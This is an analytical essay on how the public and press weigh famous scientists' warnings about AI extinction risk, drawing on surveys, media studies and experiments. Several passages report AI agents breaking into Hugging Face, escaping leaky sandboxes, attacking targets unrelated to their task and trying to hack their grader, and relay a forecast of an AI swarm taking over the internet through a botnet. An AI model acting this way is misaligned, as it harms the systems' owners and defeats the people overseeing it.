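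Neither credentials nor Hinton's own percentage will break the tie. Bengio is the most cited living scientist, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, but citations show that other researchers use his work, not that he can forecast its consequences. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that nobody knows how to estimate the percentage, 凤凰网 reports. His figure is therefore mostly evidence that he is worried, which the likelihood ratio for his warning already includes.

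### Counting the people who said nothing

A better estimate would start with a list of everyone eligible, drawn up without looking at who has warned. The list could include everyone who wrote one of the hundred most cited deep learning papers published before 2020. For each person, researchers would record whether they had warned, reassured or said nothing, when, and who was paying them at the time. They should also ask the silent ones whether a reporter had ever called, to distinguish people who turned down interviews from people who were never asked.

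Anonymous surveys avoid some of these problems, but even a perfect count would not show whether people had reached their views independently. To find that out, researchers would need to ask them what changed their minds and whom they had been talking to.

### Once the reasons are public

There is a serious objection to weighing a warning by who gives it. A scientist's opinion is useful because it is a sign that good evidence exists. Once the scientist has laid out that evidence, a listener can judge it directly, and the scientist's age, sincerity or vanity no longer matters. Someone who has checked a proof learns very little more from hearing that a famous mathematician believes it.

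This holds for listeners who can check the proof, but most people can't. Goldman distinguishes "exoteric" statements, which an outsider can assess, from "esoteric" ones, which only a specialist can. Hinton's case contains both. Anyone can follow his argument about sub-goals, but only a specialist can assess whether engineers can train a system to care about people more than about the job, and that question is close to where he and LeCun disagree.

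An outsider can still learn more than the two-to-one count shows. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes Hinton as saying about today's AI systems, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." LeCun said of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. The two men describe AI behaviour in nearly the same way. They disagree about whether better engineering will keep containing such agents as they get cleverer, which is a much narrower question than whether AI is dangerous.

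Some replies also don't address the warning. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). That doesn't answer Hinton, who is mainly worried about future AI. LeCun does answer him by arguing that AI improves gradually and in many separate areas, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. If he is right, people should get useful warnings from smaller failures first.

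Goldman thinks laypeople can also learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert keeps rebutting the other's evidence and is never rebutted in turn, that is some sign of greater expertise. He warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because people can practise them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It argues that laypeople's prospects of settling the issue themselves are extremely poor, because experts' training gives them a large advantage, and it doubts that their prospects of judging the experts reliably are much better. That seems right for a listener watching Hinton and LeCun clash on television, but it is too pessimistic about someone with a few hours to study the dispute, who can at least find out which claims the two share and which replies are beside the point.

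Even a listener who follows every step of the argument should give a little weight to who is making it. An expert knows of objections that never came up in the interview, and has usually rejected some bad arguments before giving the good one.

Goldman prefers to judge experts by their track records. Almost nobody today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see for themselves, and an astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has earned some trust. Hinton's warning about extinction can't be checked this way, because nobody would be alive to confirm that he was right. But he and LeCun also disagree about whether engineers can stop AI agents escaping from their sandboxes, and incident reports over the next few years should show which of them is closer to the truth.

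## Whether the pattern helps or distorts debate about AI risk

A warning can change what newspapers cover and what ministers talk about even if it gives a careful listener little reason to change their mind. Hinton's admirers say he got people to take a neglected danger seriously. His critics say he and a few other famous men have too much influence over which dangers people discuss.

### Press coverage and polls

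The case that Hinton helped the debate assumes that few people outside the field were paying attention to the risk of AI escaping human control, and that reporters cover a danger more when a famous builder describes it. Both assumptions are plausible, but his effect is hard to measure because several other events drew attention to AI around the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The pause letter came out on 22 March, Hinton's interviews began on 1 May, and the one-sentence extinction statement followed on 30 May. Any of these could explain a change in attention between the autumn of 2022 and the summer of 2023.

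Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. Coverage rose tenfold, and reporters increasingly quoted experts and political leaders and linked AI with danger. The team doesn't claim that ChatGPT caused the change. The articles stop on 31 May, so Hinton's interviews could have affected only the last month of coverage. Since each article is dated, a daily count of references to danger around 22 March, 1 May and 30 May might separate the events a little better.

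Polls can't show whether the warnings changed public opinion either. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, but the release of GPT-4, both statements and Hinton's warnings all fell within that period. In July 2023 a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, found that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the wording of the extinction statement. Those voters weren't asked before the statement was published, so the poll can't show that anyone changed their mind.

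The timing of the political response suggests that the pause letter did more than Hinton to prompt it. On 17 April, two weeks before his interviews, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law responded to the letter by calling for a global summit on very powerful AI. Hinton probably added to attention that was already growing fast, but no published study seems to show how much.

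### Making the concern respectable

People may keep an odd-sounding worry to themselves until someone eminent shares it. This effect is more plausible than attention alone, because ChatGPT could make AI famous without making talk of extinction acceptable. *Big bang, low bar*, a defence of taking the risk seriously, notes that the question reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech to the Parliament.

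However, she was quoting a document signed by more than 350 people, many of them famous. Goudarzi (2023) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind ahead of Hinton. A politician might have been more comfortable siding with the heads of companies than with a retired professor.

There is less evidence about junior researchers. Grace's team had also surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022, and the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent both then and in October 2023. So ChatGPT, the open letters and Hinton's interviews did not change the typical private estimate. If the pioneers affected their colleagues, they probably made those who were already worried more willing to speak, without making more people worried. By July 2026 employees of AI companies hardly needed Hinton to make speaking out safer, because Anthropic's chief executive,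 Dario Amodei, had signed their *Pacing the Frontier* petition, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

### Having nothing to sell

Retired scientists and professors also have the advantage of being able to say things that would cost a company money, though neither Hinton nor Bengio is completely free of interests. In May 2023 Hinton said he had no plans to sell his stake in Cohere, Aidan Gomez's company, because language models had many helpful uses in medicine and elsewhere (Courthouse News' *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*). The stake could make him prefer remedies that leave such companies in business. Bengio is the only one of the three Turing laureates who never took a job at a technology giant, but his laboratory, LawZero, depends on donors who are worried about AI.

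### Goodell's visible scientists

For her Stanford doctorate, which became the book *The visible scientists* (1977), Rae Goodell studied scientists who become public figures. In August 1972 she asked a panel of 24 people, mostly science writers, which scientists were most visible to the public. They named 39, and she did 95 interviews. According to AIP's *NRC takes a closer look at plutonium recycling*, a 1975 page of physics news that also covered her thesis, she described the visible scientists as "knowledgeable, articulate, dramatic, persistent and sophisticated about press operations". Most had made their scientific reputations before they became public figures. They then spoke mainly about policy, and for themselves rather than for their profession.

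The biologist Barry Commoner came first, with 19 panel members naming him. Linus Pauling and Edward Teller were near the top, and George Wald, James Watson and Hyman Rickover were also on the list. Wald and Watson, who later joined the dispute over recombinant DNA, were therefore famous before it began. Paul Berg, who was joining DNA from different organisms that year, wasn't on the list.

Goodell worried that a few scientists who dominate the news can distort an issue, because the public never hears from the others. A later study, described by Ryazanov and colleagues, examined thirty years of British and American coverage and found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the media space. Women made up only 6 per cent of the experts, and reporters favoured industry experts over academics.

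The same thing happened during the coronavirus pandemic, when the news media kept going back to the same group of men even in fields with plenty of women. *Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting* (2023) found that women received 24 per cent of expert mentions, although epidemiology and public health have at least as many women as men.

AI researchers are too divided for a few men to represent them. In July 2023 BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, organized a letter from technologists who rejected what Fortune (2023) called doomsday predictions. BCS had already said the proposed pause was unrealistic and would help bad actors. When Field asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that people think it is impossible. Another thought the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and a third wrote that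 the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all!"

Prominent scientists don't necessarily hold unusual opinions. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is within the ordinary range for researchers, as Grace's survey showed, and so is LeCun's low estimate. But a reader who sees only those two will picture a field split into two camps, when most researchers are somewhere between them or are worried about something else.

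### The reply to the pause letter

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper about language models that led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru and three of her co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, criticized the letter in a statement on 31 March 2023. They said they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking to help people distinguish real from synthetic media, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and directed attention to imagined "powerful digital minds" (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

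*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after Google, argues instead that the harms are "real and present" and result from what people and companies do when they deploy automated systems. It says regulators should therefore focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also said the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter and had the Musk Foundation as a major donor.

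There are two arguments that warnings about extinction distort the debate, and people usually answer only one of them. The familiar one is that attention is limited and extinction is more dramatic than a biased hiring program, so present harms will get less attention. The other is that when people blame a future machine, they stop blaming the managers who bought the hiring program. This could happen even if attention were unlimited.

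A 2023 *Nature* editorial took up the argument about attention, telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* answers with the risk-management principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. A one in a thousand chance of killing eight billion people means eight million deaths on average. This is a good reason not to dismiss the risk as unlikely, but it doesn't establish how much attention to take away from harms that are certain.

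### Testing whether extinction crowds out other worries

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the attention argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Three treatment groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as an existential risk, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

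Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The main question in the first study was about what AI was capable of causing. The researchers later realized that this mixed up how likely a harm was with how serious it would be, so they added separate questions.

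The table shows how people's ratings of immediate harms changed after they read about existential risk. If reading about extinction made people less concerned about immediate harms, the numbers should be negative.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 |
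| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one number in the table is negative. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it didn't reappear in the larger third study. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction they could expect three or four significant results by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. The only result in the table that was clearly significant after the correction is the increase in Study 1, which goes against the crowding-out argument. The existential headlines did make participants think AI more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But a year after Hinton's interviews, participants still thought immediate harms were more likely.

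This is decent evidence that alarming headlines don't make individuals stop caring about present harms. It doesn't test how Hinton himself affects people, since the experiments compared topics, not speakers. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following the news for three years. The experiments didn't involve trade-offs either. The existential headlines didn't replace others that the control group saw, and people could rate every danger highly, whereas an editor filling a front page or a minister planning a summit has to leave something out.

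*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the dispute and similarly concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also describes an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

The evidence about institutions is patchy. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) covers 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, more than any other group, and politicians wrote 14. Sweden has well-known professors who warn about existential risk, including Max Tegmark, who started the pause letter, yet the emphasis on short-term risks grew from 2022 onwards. The sample is small, and three researchers divided the articles between them, so one person's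 judgement often decided how an article's risk was classified. The EU's AI law, which the Parliament passed in March 2024, also deals largely with present uses.

Britain's summit in November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Before it began, more than 100 trade unions, charities and individual experts wrote to the prime minister, calling it a missed opportunity and saying it had marginalized the workers and communities AI was affecting most. Crowding out is most likely at a summit because the guest list is fixed and the meetings last only two days. Funders' records could show whether it has happened to research budgets, but nobody seems to have checked this for AI.

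### An evening at Harvard

The 2026 study of a Harvard audience tested something closer to a live warning. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so they were measuring their own effect on the audience.

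About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title, advertised mainly to Harvard staff and a bookshop's mailing list. Before anyone spoke, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40 per cent agreed.

The rise in the median estimate from 50 to 70 per cent overstates how persuasive the evening was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their estimates. The question also included the assumption that companies would go ahead largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates both times. The 20 per cent of self-described experts who lowered their estimates were two people out of ten.

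Newcomers changed their views most, and their confidence also rose most. No famous builder was in the room, so the builders' supporters can't assume that fame is what persuades people. But newcomers also have the least knowledge to check a speaker's claims against, so a one-sided choice of speakers would mislead them most.

### Godfathers and atomic bombs

Journalists often call Hinton, Bengio and LeCun "godfathers" of AI. In 2026 Forlini's headline used the word for LeCun and Kennedy's used it for Hinton, so it can't help readers decide which of the two to believe. The open letters of 2023 also encouraged readers to compare reputations, but with longer lists of names. The extinction statement contained no argument, so readers could only count or recognize its signatories.

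Most people can't assess the technical claims and have to trust somebody. A quarrel between named people also gets more readers than a survey. But the quarrel hides what they agree on, and it leaves out people whose work bears on the remaining disagreement, such as security researchers who know how well a sandbox contains an AI system.

The comparison with the atomic bomb has a different problem. It makes the danger vivid, and it reminds people that rival governments have managed to limit a weapon by treaty. It also imports assumptions that may not fit AI:

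- Everybody knew after Hiroshima that the bomb worked, whereas no AI has taken over and experts disagree about whether one could.
- Inspectors can look for uranium and the large plants that enrich it. A trained model is a file that somebody can copy, although the advanced chips used to train it are easier to count.
- Governments built the bomb and decided whether to use it, while private companies are building the leading AI systems and selling them to the public.
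- A bomb does nothing until someone sets it off. If Hinton is right about sub-goals, an AI might act against the country that built it, so winning the race would be no protection.

The last difference matters most, because comparing AI with the bomb can persuade people to build AI faster. Most scientists who make the comparison want governments to restrain AI. But in November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first.

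A nuclear accident is arguably a closer match for AI risk than a nuclear weapon. Kennedy wrote that Hinton had warned of an AI "Chernobyl", a comparison that suggests the danger is negligence with a useful technology and the remedy is inspectors and operating limits. No experiment seems to have tested which comparison people find more convincing, or which policies each leads them to support.

### Danger as advertising

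Critics of the AI companies suspect that talk of extinction helps the companies commercially. In their view, it makes AI products seem very powerful, which attracts investors and customers. They also expect politicians to ask the companies for advice, and perhaps to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the May 2023 statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". In Scientific American, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna accused corporate laboratories of misdirecting regulators to "imaginary scenarios".

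Kennedy points out that when investors rushed to buy Anthropic's shares in 2026, the company had yet to make a net profit and had committed a trillion dollars to infrastructure. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told her the rush felt like "the last plane out of Saigon", with people buying because they were nervous and thought it was their last chance to make money. But investors may have bought because of the company's sales and despite its warnings. Nobody has measured how much each affected demand for the shares.

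The argument that warnings about AI serve as advertising explains companies' warnings better than Hinton's, because he had left Google and didn't need to impress its customers. A warning can also be true even if it is good for business. The scenarios in these warnings were imaginary in 2023, but AI agents have since broken into real companies' computers.

One way to tell a warning from an advertisement is to look at what the speaker offers to give up. Chief executives gave up nothing by signing the extinction statement. Letting outsiders inspect the training of a new model and report what they find requires some sacrifice, and accepting a legal limit on how fast they can build would require a much larger one.

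### When company heads give the warnings

The heads of AI companies made much more specific warnings in 2026. In January Amodei published an essay on the risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought it was worth reading more for its remedies than its warnings. In June Anthropic called for slowing or suspending development, and in July Altman said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. Then Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI.

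He gave two reasons. AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI, so progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had also attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is more useful than most because people will be able to check it by September 2027.

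Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access regardless of what its competitors did. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed that AI should slow down (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), and Altman promised similar outside oversight. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

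All this makes Hinton less necessary for drawing attention to the risk. A minister who wants to mention extinction can quote the people selling the technology. But Hinton can still contribute to the debate about what to do. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and wrote in September that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may be right on both points, but he is a poor judge of them because he runs a company that would lose a great deal from a halt. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, which leaves that decision with Anthropic.

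Hinton can ask whether the companies should be developing AI at all. In November he said that people might have been better off never developing it, TechRadar reported. A chief executive would be unlikely to say so in the month of a share sale. When every leading company favours a managed slowdown, somebody has to argue for the alternatives, including a halt and LeCun's view that no slowdown is needed.

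Senior independent scientists probably matter less than they did in 2023 for raising the alarm, and somewhat more for judging what the companies propose. On questions of fact, though, their age and fame are a weak substitute for the access that outside evaluators would have.

### What reporters and readers can do

When a few people stand in for a whole field, the obvious remedy is to report the spread of expert opinion. A newspaper could give the share of researchers who put the risk above 10 per cent and the share who put it very low, instead of quoting one man's number. In a 2016 experiment, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists on a panel agreed with various statements, and let some participants also read a comment from each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling the nearly unanimous questions from the divided ones, even though they had seen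 the same numbers. The result supports reporting survey figures, but an article that then sets Hinton against LeCun may lose much of the benefit.

The evidence for naming a speaker's interests is more mixed. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the guesses were high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, apparently because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. It would probably be better for the reporter to look up the interests and say which position they favor. For example, "Hinton owns shares in an AI company" sounds damaging unless the reporter adds that strict rules would make the shares worth less.

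Some evidence also supports quoting the argument along with the name. In the experiment with Mark Lynas's change of mind about genetically modified crops, viewers' opinion of his arguments mattered far more than their opinion of him. Neither experiment was about AI, and Lynas was rebutting fears rather than raising them, so this approach is reasonable for AI warnings but not proven.

Goodell suggested two remedies in the 1970s. She wanted more scientists to speak up, but the coronavirus study suggests that having experts available isn't enough if reporters keep calling the same ones. She also wanted scientists to say when they were speaking as authorities and when as concerned citizens. Nobody seems to have tested whether audiences take notice of that distinction.
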